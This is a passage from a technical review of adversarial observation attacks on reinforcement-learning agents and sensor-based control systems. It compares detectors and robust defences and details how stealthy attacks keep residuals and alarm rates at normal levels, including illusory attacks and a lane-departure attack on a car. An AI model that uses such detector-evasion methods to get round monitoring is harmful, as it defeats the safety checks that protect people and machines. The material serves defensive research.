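If each altered frame has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, independently of the others, an attacker who alters one frame has a 90% chance of escaping detection. That chance falls to 66% with four altered frames and to about 0.2% with 60, or four seconds of play. But if the attacker can lower the chance of an alarm per frame to the false alarm rate, alarms don't help the defender detect the attack, because untampered play would produce just as many.

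An attacker could try this against Visual Foresight, because it misses altered frames that leave the action unchanged. The frames an attacker alters in preparation only have to distort a later forecast, so they may trigger no more alarms than ordinary frames. Visual Foresight also checks each frame separately, so ten slightly suspicious frames in a row count for no more than one.

Attack studies often leave this question open. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which studies agents that control a power system, notes that a false observation must be plausible given the one before it. None of the attack papers it reviewed had tested whether their attacks were stealthy. Its own check compares all the true observations from an episode with all the altered ones, using a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come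 from the same distribution. This favours the detector, since a defender would not normally have the true observations.

Tekgul and colleagues' action-based detector, AD3, does accumulate evidence over time. It learns the normal pattern of actions from 12 episodes in a safe environment. Suppose a Pong agent that has just moved up normally reverses direction 5% of the time. If it starts reversing 30% of the time, something is probably wrong. AD3 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the gap between the current episode and the normal pattern, and another 24 safe episodes to set the threshold for that gap.

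The record of the agent's actions is another kind of memory that the attacker cannot rewrite, though the attacker can influence which actions enter it. Long attacks leave many unusual actions in this record. AD3's perfect results in Pong, which held for agents trained with three different algorithms, are the best evidence in these experiments that attacking longer is risky.

But AD3 needs a lot of evidence. In Pong it discards its scores for the first 400 decisions (about 27 seconds), because the early counts are unstable, and then evaluates them over a window of 200 decisions (about 13 seconds). With Visual Foresight's buffer, a one-off attacker has to alter four frames instead of one, which is still far too few for AD3 to detect. Running both defences together would therefore give little protection against brief attacks.

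The weak results in other games fit this explanation. A Breakout game under attack can end after only 112 decisions. Tekgul and colleagues shortened the waiting period to 60 decisions and the window to 40, but precision and recall were both 0.2 against OSFW(U) on one agent. In Freeway, AD3 missed up to half of the attacked episodes in some settings. Some of the missed attacks changed only 20–30% of the actions, though the agent's return stayed high in those cases.

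AD3 can't repair a bad action, either. In Pong, Tekgul and colleagues counted a game as not lost if the alarm came before the computer opponent reached 21 points, assuming the agent could then suspend play. By this measure the agent lost no games. That rule suits a game, but many robots cannot stop safely mid-task, and an attacker who only wants the agent to stop would have succeeded.

Tekgul and colleagues did not test AD3 against an adaptive attacker. They suggest that an attacker could evade it by attacking less often, or by using a few perturbations to lure the agent into a particular state. They expect less frequent attacks to do less damage, which is probably right if the attacker just spaces them out evenly. But the timed attack that Lin, Hong and colleagues described in 2017 did as much damage as attacking at every step, even though it skipped most steps. A similar attack, with its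 timing adjusted to keep AD3's score low, would be a much harder test.

Other detectors have faced adaptive attackers. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) reports that its detector, INRD, remained effective against several attacks designed specifically to evade it. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) sets out how to build such an attack on a defence that detects altered observations and then cleans them up. The attacker treats the cleaning network and the policy as one combined network. Within its budget, it looks for the observation $\hat{o}_t$ that maximises

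$$l_{\text{op}}(o_t, \hat{o}_t) + l_{\text{det}}(o_t, \hat{o}_t)$$

The first term measures how far the false observation moves the agent's action. The second measures how far the detector's output remains from the true observation $o_t$, so it is large when the detector fails to correct the attack.

An attacker could adapt this method to Visual Foresight by replacing the second term with a penalty for disagreement between the two action distributions. AD3 would be harder to attack this way because its score depends on hundreds of past actions. The attacker would have to plan which actions to provoke, and when, over a whole episode.

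## Does memory make the agent's decisions harder to corrupt?

An agent can use its history to check for attacks, but it can also use it to choose better actions from unreliable observations without deciding whether an attack is under way. For example, a Pong agent that remembers the ball's path can rely less on a single frame that shows the ball somewhere else.

### The state-adversarial decision process

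Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and others introduced the usual model of this problem in 2020. They called it the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, or SA-MDP, and the robust training that Tekgul and colleagues compared with Visual Foresight takes its name from it. The model adds an attacker $\nu$ to an ordinary Markov decision process. At each step,

$$\hat{s}_t \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s_t),\;\; \hat{s}_t \in \mathcal{B}(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

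The attacker sees the true state $s_t$ and replaces it with a false one, $\hat{s}_t$, from a permitted set $\mathcal{B}(s_t)$. This set usually contains every state in which each number is within epsilon of its true value. The agent acts on the false state, but the reward and the next state depend on the true one. Researchers still use this model, for example in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025).

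Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that if the agent has a fixed policy and no memory, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which its actions are the false states and its reward is the agent's loss. The attacker can therefore learn an attack by reinforcement learning, running the agent without access to its weights or gradients. If the attacker is fixed instead, the agent faces a partially observable process. The best policy in such a process generally depends on past observations and actions, which is the formal reason for giving the agent a memory.

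Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a target and several traps. The agent stores its policy in a table, so the attacker cannot exploit a neural network's errors. The attacker can only report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one, but this is enough to make the agent hit a trap repeatedly. An agent without memory must respond the same way whenever it receives a given report, even though it could be in any of several cells. When they computed a policy that uses history, it needed only eight internal memory states to earn an almost perfect reward against the same attacker.

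That policy works well against one fixed attacker, but an adaptive attacker would study it and change its attack. Exact solutions also can't feasibly be computed for problems much larger than a grid. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained recurrent networks against an attacker that keeps learning.

### Recurrent policies against a learned attacker

Their method, *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA), alternates between training the attacker against the current agent and training the agent against the current attacker. They tested it on four simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. The agents receive between 11 and 111 numbers describing the robot's body. Some policies were feedforward networks, which have no memory between steps, and others used an LSTM.

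Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each combination of robot and method, attacked each agent in six ways, and reported the one with median robustness. The table shows that agent's average return over 50 episodes under the most damaging attack.

| Robot | Feedforward, ordinary training | LSTM, ordinary training | Feedforward, ATLA | LSTM, ATLA | LSTM, ATLA and smoothness training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
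| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

Memory helped little without robust training. The ordinary LSTM agents for Ant and HalfCheetah still had negative returns, which can mean that the attacker made the robot run backwards. With ATLA, the LSTM did better than the feedforward network on all four robots. The advantage was clearest for Walker2d, at about 45%. For HalfCheetah it was 315 points, while the standard deviations between episodes were 1,488 and 2,097, so the HalfCheetah result is weak evidence.

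The last column adds a penalty, like the one in SA-MDP training, for policies that react sharply to small input changes. For Ant, this raised the return by about 3,000 points, far more than memory did. A feedforward Ant agent trained with a similar penalty and no learned attacker reached 2,511, well above the 716 of the LSTM with ATLA alone. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two weaknesses. The network can respond wrongly to a slightly altered input, which the penalty addresses, and the policy can be poorly suited to unreliable observations, which memory and a learned attacker address. Ant's 111 input numbers probably give an attacker more ways to exploit the first weakness.

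The LSTM results may also slightly overstate how much memory protects the agent. The proof that an attacker can learn the worst possible attack assumes an agent without memory. Against a recurrent agent, the best false observation depends on the agent's hidden state as well as the robot's true state, so the best attack is harder to learn and the attacker may fall further short of it.

### Working out where the agent must be

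An LSTM may learn to infer the true state, but nothing forces it to. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, make the inference explicit. Their agent keeps a *belief*, the set $M_t$ of true states that are consistent with everything it has observed and done. After each action $a_t$, it works out which states it could have reached and keeps those that the new report allows:

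$$M_{t+1} = \{s' : p(s' \mid s, a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in M_t\} \,\cap\, \mathcal{B}(\hat{s}_{t+1})$$

Suppose a robot moves one cell to the right at each step along a corridor, and the attacker can misreport its position by at most one cell.

| Step | True position | Reported position | Allowed by this report | Left after using history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
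| 2 | 7 | 7 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 8, 9, 10 | 8 |

After three reports, two of them false, the robot knows exactly where it is. When several positions remain, it picks the action whose worst outcome is best:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \min_{s \in M_t} Q(s,a)$$

$Q$ is the agent's estimate of future reward. If $Q$ for moving left is 10 from one possible position and −5 from another, while $Q$ for moving right is 4 from both, the agent moves right.

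With many continuous numbers, the agent can't compute this set exactly. Sun and Zheng's agent, BP-DQN, approximates it with a recurrent network that keeps several weighted guesses about the true state, called particles, and updates them after each observation. In a continuous grid world where the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb, a gradient-based attack with an epsilon of 0.5 reduced an ordinary DQN agent's average return from 157 to −53. BP-DQN scored 176 under the same attack.

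They also tested the two parts of the method separately under this attack. Caution without the belief scored −71, and the belief without caution scored 46. These averages cover only ten episodes and vary a lot, but the agent appears to need both parts. With caution alone, the agent has to guard against every state within epsilon of the report, which may leave no good action. If it has only the belief, it acts as if its single best guess were certain.

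Sun and Zheng trained the belief network on episodes in which both the agent and the attacker acted at random. A deliberate attacker could produce very different sequences. They call attacks that exploit or manipulate the belief an open problem.

Their version for Atari games, DP-DQN, cleans the current input instead of inferring the state from history. It does this with a *diffusion model*, a network trained to turn noisy images back into normal ones, and then chooses cautiously among several cleaned versions. In Pong, with an epsilon of about 0.06, the strongest attack drove three other agents to scores of −20 or −21, while DP-DQN averaged 19.3. Cleaning alone reached 18.8, so choosing cautiously added little here.

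This works because pixel attacks usually produce images that could never occur in the game. For instance, the white bar in Pong always has a grey level of 236, but an attack of this size scatters its pixels between 221 and 251, and the diffusion model can undo that. If the false frame were a normal Pong image with the ball in the wrong place, it would contain no impossible grey levels for the model to correct. Attackers can use diffusion models too, as in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

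### Attacks that change slowly

An attacker who knows about the belief can defeat it in the corridor by always reporting a position one cell to the left of the true one. The reports are then 5, 6 and 7, which allow positions 4 to 6, 5 to 7 and 6 to 8. Each set is the previous one moved one cell to the right, because the false path obeys the same rules as the true one. The robot can therefore never use its history to rule out a position, and it stays as uncertain as it was at the start.

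Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, study attackers of roughly this kind, though for a different reason. They point out that real disturbances such as wind rarely reverse direction from one moment to the next, while most robust training prepares agents for perturbations that can. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at time $t$, their attacker must satisfy two limits:

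$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon, \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar\epsilon$$

The limit on how much the perturbation can change per step, $\bar\epsilon$, is usually set to a fifth of $\epsilon$, so the attacker needs at least five steps to go from no perturbation to the full one. A steady push in one direction can be harder to withstand than one that keeps changing direction. One robot, trained with an earlier robust method, kept its balance under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under these more gradual ones.

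Their training method, GRAD, treats the problem as a game and keeps a growing collection of agents and attackers. In each round it trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing attackers and a new attacker against a mixture of the existing agents, then recalculates the mixtures. The agent therefore can't specialise in beating the latest attacker, as it might in ATLA. The agents and attackers all use LSTMs, so these attackers can use history.

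On five simulated robots, GRAD agents scored 45% higher on average than the strongest competing method under slowly changing attacks. In another test, Liang and colleagues limited how far each perturbation could move from the average of the previous ten. GRAD scored 2,736 on the Humanoid robot, against 2,017 for the next best method, but its lead on HalfCheetah was only 5%.

These gains come mostly from the training, since the ATLA agents used the same kind of LSTM. Some of GRAD's lead may be due to longer training, because on the three simpler robots it trained for 10 million steps, while the ATLA agents trained for 2 million.

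Liang and colleagues also report a result that casts doubt on worst-case scores in general. When they relaxed the limit on $\bar\epsilon$, the attacks on one earlier type of robust agent became less damaging. Relaxing the limit can't weaken the best possible attack, because the attacker can still change its perturbation slowly. The training must therefore have failed to find the better attack in the larger space. This means the return under the "strongest" learned attack is an upper estimate of the true worst-case return, for GRAD as well as for ATLA.

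Slow change also doesn't guarantee that a false history is believable. A constant error in a joint's reported angle is consistent with the joint's true speed, but a constant error in its reported speed conflicts with how fast the angle changes. Both errors satisfy GRAD's limits, but a prediction model could detect the one in the speed.

### Cleaning observations with earlier estimates

Like DP-DQN, *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) uses a diffusion model, but unlike DP-DQN it uses history. It takes the noisy current state, the agent's last action and the last few estimates of the state (typically four), and removes the noise in a few steps. It does this 50 times in parallel and averages the results. The agent acts on this average, which DMBP then stores and uses to clean the next observation.

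Unlike Visual Foresight, DMBP never stores raw observations, so an attacker's false state has to get through the cleaning process before it can affect later estimates.

DMBP works with policies that have already been trained on recorded data. Yang and Xu tested it with five such policies on the D4RL benchmark, where a score of 100 is roughly expert performance. The table shows results for two of them on Hopper, both trained on a dataset of mixed quality, with a noise limit of 0.10.

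| Condition | Diffusion QL | With DMBP | CQL | With DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 33.9 | 94.9 | 66.3 | 95.9 |
| Attack that changes the action most | 9.9 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 88.9 |
| Attack that most lowers estimated reward | 51.2 | 62.5 | 84.6 | 87.5 |

Without any noise, Diffusion QL scored 95.7 and CQL 96.9. So DMBP removed almost all the harm from random noise, but left much of the harm from deliberate attacks on Diffusion QL. In a few other cases it lowered scores. For example, with policies trained on expert data, it reduced Diffusion QL's score from 66.7 to 59.2 under the attack on estimated reward.

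This attacker was partly adaptive. It drew 20 random false states, ran each through DMBP and sent the one that did the most harm after cleaning. Few tests of memory-based defences give the attacker this much access to the defence. But 20 random draws are a weak search in an 11-dimensional space, and the attacker considered only the immediate effect. A stronger attacker would follow gradients through DMBP to find states that corrupt the next several estimates, even if they do no immediate harm.

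DMBP's derivation also assumes that the agent knows the first state exactly, which gives it a reliable starting point that the robot in the corridor lacked. If an attacker or a faulty sensor shifts the readings from the beginning, that starting point is wrong too. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that DMBP performs poorly for this reason when sensor readings carry an unknown offset. The paper's method forecasts the state separately, uses the forecasts to estimate and subtract the offset, and only then applies DMBP.

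### How long can one false observation matter?

Memory can also prolong the effect of an attack after the attack has ended. Suppose the robot in the corridor is at position 6 and, just once, the attacker exceeds the assumed limit and reports position 4. The robot concludes that it is at 3, 4 or 5. It then moves right, so it expects to be at 4, 5 or 6. The next report correctly gives position 7, which the robot takes to mean 6, 7 or 8. Only 6 fits both sets, so the robot is certain that it is at 6 when it is at 7. If every later report is accurate, its estimate stays one cell off indefinitely, because it attributes the one-cell difference to the attacker.

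A robot with no memory would have recovered at the next accurate observation, and one with a stack of four frames would have recovered after four decisions. An LSTM may take much longer. If the effect of a false observation on its hidden state shrinks by 10% per step, about 12% of the effect remains after 20 steps, compared with about 82% if it shrinks by 1% per step. Training tends to favour slow forgetting in tasks that require a long memory, and a single false observation could do the most lasting harm in those same tasks.

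The experiments with ATLA and GRAD don't measure how long one corrupted observation affects an agent, because their attackers perturb every observation. To test this directly, researchers could alter only one observation and record how long the agent's actions differ from those of an unattacked copy. They could then compare agents that use an LSTM with agents that use a stack of frames.

The closest evidence comes from DMBP, in which each estimate depends on earlier ones, much as hidden states do. Yang and Xu first trained it in the usual way, to clean one state at a time from a correct history. When this version had to work from its own estimates, small errors built up until the Hopper robot's estimated path was far from the true one. They then trained it to clean several states in a row, using its own earlier estimates for the later ones. With sequences of six or more states, it still made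 mistakes at some steps, but these no longer ruined later estimates.

So a system can learn to recover from its own errors if its training includes them. But the errors in this test came from random noise. Noise pushes the estimate in a different direction at each step, so its effects partly cancel out, whereas an attacker would choose errors that add up.

### A guarantee for the whole episode

All of these results depend on the attacks the researchers tried. Sun and Zheng do prove a limit on how much reward a simplified version of their cautious method can lose, but the limit contains the factor $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, the factor is 19,900, which makes the limit too large to be useful in practice.

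Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) prove a more useful guarantee in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The guarantee builds on *randomized smoothing*, a defence for image classifiers that adds Gaussian noise to the input before the network processes it. For a single image, the noisy versions of the original and the attacked copy follow Gaussian distributions with the same shape but different centres. If the distance between the centres is small compared with the noise, the distributions overlap heavily, and the classifier's output can't differ much between them.

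This reasoning fails when the attacker adapts to the agent's behavior. Suppose the attacker leaves the first observation alone and watches how the agent responds to the random noise in it. If the noise leads the agent into a bad move, the attacker shifts the second observation. Otherwise it does nothing. The shift in the second observation then depends on the noise in the first, so the distribution of attacked sequences is no longer a shifted copy of the original Gaussian, and the proof for single images doesn't apply.

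Kumar and colleagues repair the proof with an adaptive version of the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*. The original lemma, from 1933, describes the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. Here it identifies the worst case, the set of successful outcomes that would lose the most probability under a given attack. The adaptive version shows that no attacker, however it reacts, can do more harm than a simple one could in the worst possible game. The simple attacker uses its whole budget to change a single number in the first observation. This attack is one fixed shift, so the two distributions are again Gaussians with the same shape.

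The budget $B$ covers the whole episode. If $\epsilon_t$ is the perturbation at time $t$, the attacker must keep

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\epsilon_t\|_2^2} \le B$$

It may spread this over every step or save it for the moments that matter most. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent succeeds when nobody attacks but the noise is present, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. The probability of success under attack is then at least

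$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

If $p$ is 0.9 and $B$ equals $\sigma$, the guarantee is $\Phi(0.28)$, or about 0.61, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. In the worst possible game, the agent wins whenever the noise added to the first number stays below $1.28\sigma$, which happens 90% of the time. If the attacker adds $\sigma$ to that number, the agent wins only when the noise stays below $0.28\sigma$, which happens 61% of the time. With a budget of $\sigma/2$ the guarantee is 0.78, and with a budget of $2\sigma$ it is 0.24.

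The agent's memory makes no difference to this result. The proof allows the agent and the environment to depend on the full history, so it covers agents that use a stack of frames, an LSTM or a belief state. The guarantee already allows for an agent that carries one false observation to the end of the episode, because in the worst-case game the first observation decides the whole outcome. Kumar and colleagues also show that no one can improve the formula without further assumptions about the game.

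In their experiments, as in the UAP-O attack, the attacker could alter each frame only once, before the agent stored it.

Kumar and colleagues tested agents on two Atari games, Pong and Freeway, and two simple control tasks, and estimated the success rates from 10,000 episodes. Each Pong episode ended after one point, which usually takes about 100 steps. For Pong and for Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, the guaranteed performance of the smoothed agents was better than the actual performance of undefended agents under attack. The smoothed agents did much better than guaranteed when attacked, but it was unclear whether the guarantee was too low or the attack too weak. For full games of Pong, the guarantees did not scale with the length of the game.

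The guarantee covers only very small attacks on images. If an attacker changes all 7,056 pixels of a frame by 0.01, as in Tekgul and colleagues' experiments, the change to that frame has an L2 norm of 0.84. Over 100 frames, the combined change has a norm of 8.4. To guarantee even the 61% in the example above, the agent would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 to pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would hide the ball. Smoothing is better suited to agents with few input numbers, or to defending against attackers who can act only briefly.

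Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), whose *Illusory Attacks* is mainly about attacks that avoid detection, likewise find that smoothing can protect an agent when the attacker's budget is small, but that such defences can fail when it is larger. Their budget applies to each step separately, so over 100 steps an attacker can reach a total ten times as large. Against larger attacks, they recommend using a detector and taking countermeasures when it raises an alarm.

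## How much harm can an attacker do without raising an alarm?

Control engineers studied this question before anyone attacked an Atari agent. Many of their controllers contain a *Kalman filter*, which forecasts each sensor reading from a model of the machine and uses part of the residual, the difference between the reading and the forecast, to correct its estimate of the machine's state. An attacker who falsifies the readings tries to make that estimate wrong while keeping the residuals small enough to pass for noise. The possible harm depends on how the detector treats a long run of small residuals and on whether small errors stay small in that machine.

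### Judging each step or adding up the steps

The simplest test compares each residual with a fixed limit. In a common version, the chi-squared test, the detector first scales the residual by its normal variation, so one limit can cover several sensors. A residual just below the limit does not raise an alarm, however often it recurs.

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a test that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far the residuals exceed an allowance:

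$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + |r_t| - b)$$

Here $r_t$ is the residual, $b$ is the allowance for normal error, and the detector raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold. $C_t$ can't fall below zero, so an attacker can't build up a negative total from small residuals to offset large ones later.

Suppose there is no noise, and a robot in a corridor forecasts its next position by adding its latest movement to the last position it accepted. If the attacker reports each position slightly further along than the forecast, the robot accepts the report. Its error then grows at each step by the residual, which is the difference between the reported and forecast positions.

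| Test | Setting | Largest undetected error after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step alone | Limit of 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| CUSUM | Allowance of 0.2, threshold of 2 | 22 | 202 |

Against the single-step test, the attacker can add 1 at every step. Against CUSUM, it can add 0.2 at every step, or 20 over 100 steps, without raising the running total, and it can also let the total rise to 2 once. If it adds 1 at every step, the total grows by 0.8 a step and the alarm goes off at the third step.

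In this example, keeping a record of past residuals cuts the undetected error by 78%. The remaining error still grows with the length of the attack, at a rate that depends on the allowance and not on the threshold. The allowance has to be at least as large as the average normal residual, because otherwise sensor noise alone would push the total up until the alarm went off. The noise therefore determines how fast an attacker can drift unnoticed. CUSUM alone would also miss a single jump of 2.2, more than twice the limit of the simpler test, so it makes sense to run both.

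### Errors that grow by themselves

The limit of 22 holds because an error in the robot's position stays the same size until the attacker adds to it. In some other machines, an error grows on its own. An inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright on a pivot, leans further and further unless a controller keeps correcting it.

Suppose the lean $x_t$ grows by 10% at each step, and the controller subtracts 0.6 times the lean that the sensor reports. With honest reports, the lean is multiplied by 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 each time and soon disappears. Now an attacker reports $e_t = x_t - s_t$ instead of the true lean, where $s_t$ starts at 0.001 and grows by 10% a step, just as an uncorrected lean would. The next report is

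$$e_{t+1} = (1.1x_t - 0.6e_t) - 1.1s_t = 0.5e_t$$

The reported lean halves at every step, as it should. Only the first false report leaves a residual, of 0.001, so the CUSUM total from the corridor example stays at zero. But the controller never corrects the part of the lean that the attacker has hidden, which grows to $0.001 \times 1.1^{100}$, or about 13.8, after 100 steps. Random disturbances would not reveal the attack, because they move the true and reported leans by the same amount.

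Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, develop this idea for machines that are controlled partly from camera images. They call an attack *ε-stealthy* if no detector, at any time, can catch it with a probability more than ε above that detector's false alarm rate. If ε is 0.1, for example, a detector that raises false alarms 3% of the time can catch the attack at most 13% of the time. (This ε measures detectability and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) An attack is ε-stealthy if the KL divergence between the attacked and normal sequences of sensor data satisfies

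$$KL \le \log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

A detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. That distance is at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-KL}}$. Setting this bound equal to ε gives the limit on the KL divergence, which is about 0.01 when ε is 0.1.

The limit applies to the total divergence over the whole sequence, however long it gets. An earlier definition limited only the average divergence per step, so a defender who observed for long enough could still detect the attack. At 0.01 per step, the total reaches 1 after 100 steps and 10 after 1,000, by which time a good detector might be almost certain that an attack is under way.

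If an attacker can falsify every sensor on a linear machine, a harmful attack of this kind exists exactly when the machine is unstable without its controller. If the lean in the example shrank by 10% a step instead of growing, the hidden part would shrink too. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) extends one direction of this result to nonlinear machines, proving that a machine is vulnerable if it is unstable by itself and its controller makes different starting states converge quickly. The second condition is a problem for engineers because it describes a good controller. The faster the controller removes small discrepancies, the faster it removes the only trace of the attack, which is left at the start.

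Khazraei and colleagues tried the attack on a simulated pendulum. A learned controller received camera images and angular velocity readings, while a second network estimated the rod's angle from the images for a chi-squared detector. The attacker began with an offset of 0.001 in both angle and angular velocity. At every step it replaced the image with one showing the rod at the false angle and changed the velocity reading to match. The pendulum ended up in the unsafe region. The detector's residuals grew somewhat when the attacker had an imprecise estimate of the true state, but they stayed at the level of normal operation for estimation errors of up to 0.05. They also stayed there when the attacker used no estimate and calculated the offset from the equations of motion.

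The attacker needed to know those equations, but not the network that interprets the images or the statistics of the noise. The attack also requires false images that match the false state. The theory proves that such images would work, but not that an attacker can make them. Making such images is easy for a rod against a plain background. In a second case, a controller trained to stay between the lane lines drives a simulated car at 25 metres a second. The attacker would shift the picture of the lines sideways and falsify the car's heading. Doing the same to a full street scene, with parked cars and shadows, would be much harder.

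If an attacker lacks a good estimate of a nonlinear machine's state, the guarantee of stealth weakens as the intended harm increases. Large errors in the defender's image network also weaken the guarantee, but deliberately making the network less accurate would be a poor defense.

### A car that leaves its lane

An attacker may not need the equations of motion either. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) simulated an attack on a car changing lanes, using recordings of normal driving instead of the equations. The attacker can read every message on the car's internal network but rewrites only one number, the car's distance from the centre of the lane.

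The attacker first fits a linear formula to the recordings to predict the next distance from the last 40 distances, steering commands and turning rates. The attacker also notes that the formula's error exceeds 0.139 metres in 1% of normal readings. A defender with full knowledge of the car would have calculated 0.1375 metres, so the attacker can use the recordings to estimate almost exactly which errors would pass as normal in a residual test.

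During the attack, the attacker sends its forecast plus an offset that rises gradually to about 1.1 metres. The controller steers until the *reported* position is correct, which moves the real car off course by about as much. The simulated car was travelling at 20 kilometres an hour in a lane that extended 0.9 metres to each side. It strayed 1.25 metres from its intended path and was outside its lane for about 9.2 of the attack's 9.6 seconds.

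Seven monitors watched the network: five neural-network detectors, a chi-squared test and a check for missing messages. The researchers set the first six to raise an alarm on 1% of normal readings.

| Attack | Largest departure | Highest alarm rate of any monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stealthy, from recordings | 1.25 m | 2.4% |
| Stealthy, with full knowledge of the car | 1.25 m | 2.2% |
| Replay earlier readings | 23 m | 79% |
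| Freeze the reading | 64 m | 66% |
| Send random values | 25 m | 99.9% |
| Block the reading | 1.0 m | 100% |

The cruder attacks mostly did more damage, but all of them set off alarms immediately or very often. An attacker avoiding detection could displace the car only modestly, as the residual tests are meant to ensure, but in a narrow lane that is enough to cause harm. With an offset four times as large, the car strayed 4.6 metres. The researchers chose the smaller offset because it was the largest at which two of the neural detectors stayed near their normal alarm rates.

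Full knowledge of the car gave the attacker no measurable advantage over having only recordings. The standard risk assessment method rates an attack as less feasible if it requires confidential design data, so the feasibility rating rose from low to high once recordings were enough.

The claim of stealth is weaker than it looks. The researchers counted an attack as stealthy if no monitor's alarm rate exceeded 3%, and every monitor checked readings one at a time. The network carries 1,000 readings a second, so a 1% false alarm rate means ten false alarms a second, too many for a defender to respond to each. A practical defence would have to track the rate of alarms. In 9.6 seconds of normal driving, a monitor would raise about 96 alarms. In the same time under attack, the monitor with the highest alarm rate would raise about 230. A defender should notice a difference that large, unless the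 unfamiliar manoeuvre caused some of the extra alarms.

By contrast, the chi-squared test raised alarms on only 0.3% of readings, about 29 where 96 would be normal. According to ud din and Ahmed, this is because the filter absorbed the false offset into its estimate. But such a low rate is itself suspicious. The attacker replaced a noisy reading with a smooth forecast, so a test for residuals that are too *small* might have caught it.

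None of the monitors was a CUSUM test. A car's position in its lane behaves like the robot's position in the corridor, in that a constant error persists without growing. The attacker therefore had to build up the full offset through a series of residuals that mostly pointed the same way. A version of CUSUM that keeps each residual's sign is designed to add up such residuals, so it would have been a harder test for the attack.

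### When the alarm comes late

Slow attacks also damage the records a defence may need afterwards. After an alarm, some recovery methods for drones and rovers ignore the sensors and steer using stored estimates of the vehicle's state. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, point out that by the time a slow attack triggers a detector, the vehicle may be well off its path.

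The DeLorean system works out the longest time that a stealthy attack could escape the vehicle's detector, and takes this delay into account when it records history for use in recovery. In the corridor example, such a limit is useful if the attacker uses residuals of 0.3. The CUSUM total then rises by 0.1 a step and the alarm goes off at step 21, so anything the robot stored more than 21 steps before the alarm is safe. The limit fails if the attacker uses residuals of 0.2, because the alarm never goes off and no cut-off is long enough.

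DeLorean also tries to identify which sensors are under attack, so that the vehicle can keep using the rest. In one test, an attacker falsified a drone's satellite positioning and accelerometer readings during take-off. An older recovery method cut off all the sensors and relied on history alone. With no altitude readings, the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of the intended 10. In a second attack, during landing, the same method put the drone down 15 metres from its target.

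On four real and two simulated vehicles, DeLorean recovered from 93% of attacks on several sensors at once, and the vehicles completed every mission under stealthy attacks. In these tests, each vehicle was assumed to start in an area free of attack, so that it had some genuine history to use for recovery.

### Keeping the whole history normal

The attacks on the pendulum and the car use the way the machine moves to hide a false offset. *Illusory attacks*, which Franzmeyer and colleagues introduced in 2022, turn the hiding itself into a constraint that an attacker can learn to satisfy. The attacker looks for the strategy $\nu$ that most reduces the agent's return while keeping

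$$KL\big(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of the agent's whole sequence of observations and actions in normal operation, and $\rho_\nu$ is the distribution under attack. In principle, a single false observation can be as far from the truth as the attacker likes, as long as it fits with what the agent has already observed and done. The attacker must therefore track the agent's history as well as the true state.

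The constraint limits how reliably any detector can catch attacks. A detector with a false alarm rate of 3% can catch at most about 17% of attacked episodes if ε is 0.1, and about 6% if ε is 0.01. These limits apply to a single episode. The divergence adds up over independent episodes, so an ε of 0.1 becomes 10 after a hundred attacks, and a defender who keeps records across episodes may eventually notice a pattern.

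Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack *perfect* if ε is zero, which means that every possible sequence of observations and actions is exactly as likely under attack as in normal operation. A detector uses such a sequence to decide whether to raise an alarm, so it must raise one equally often in both cases, whether it is CUSUM, a neural network of any size or a human observer. A detector with a 3% false alarm rate will flag 3% of attacked episodes, and recording more episodes won't help it detect the attack.

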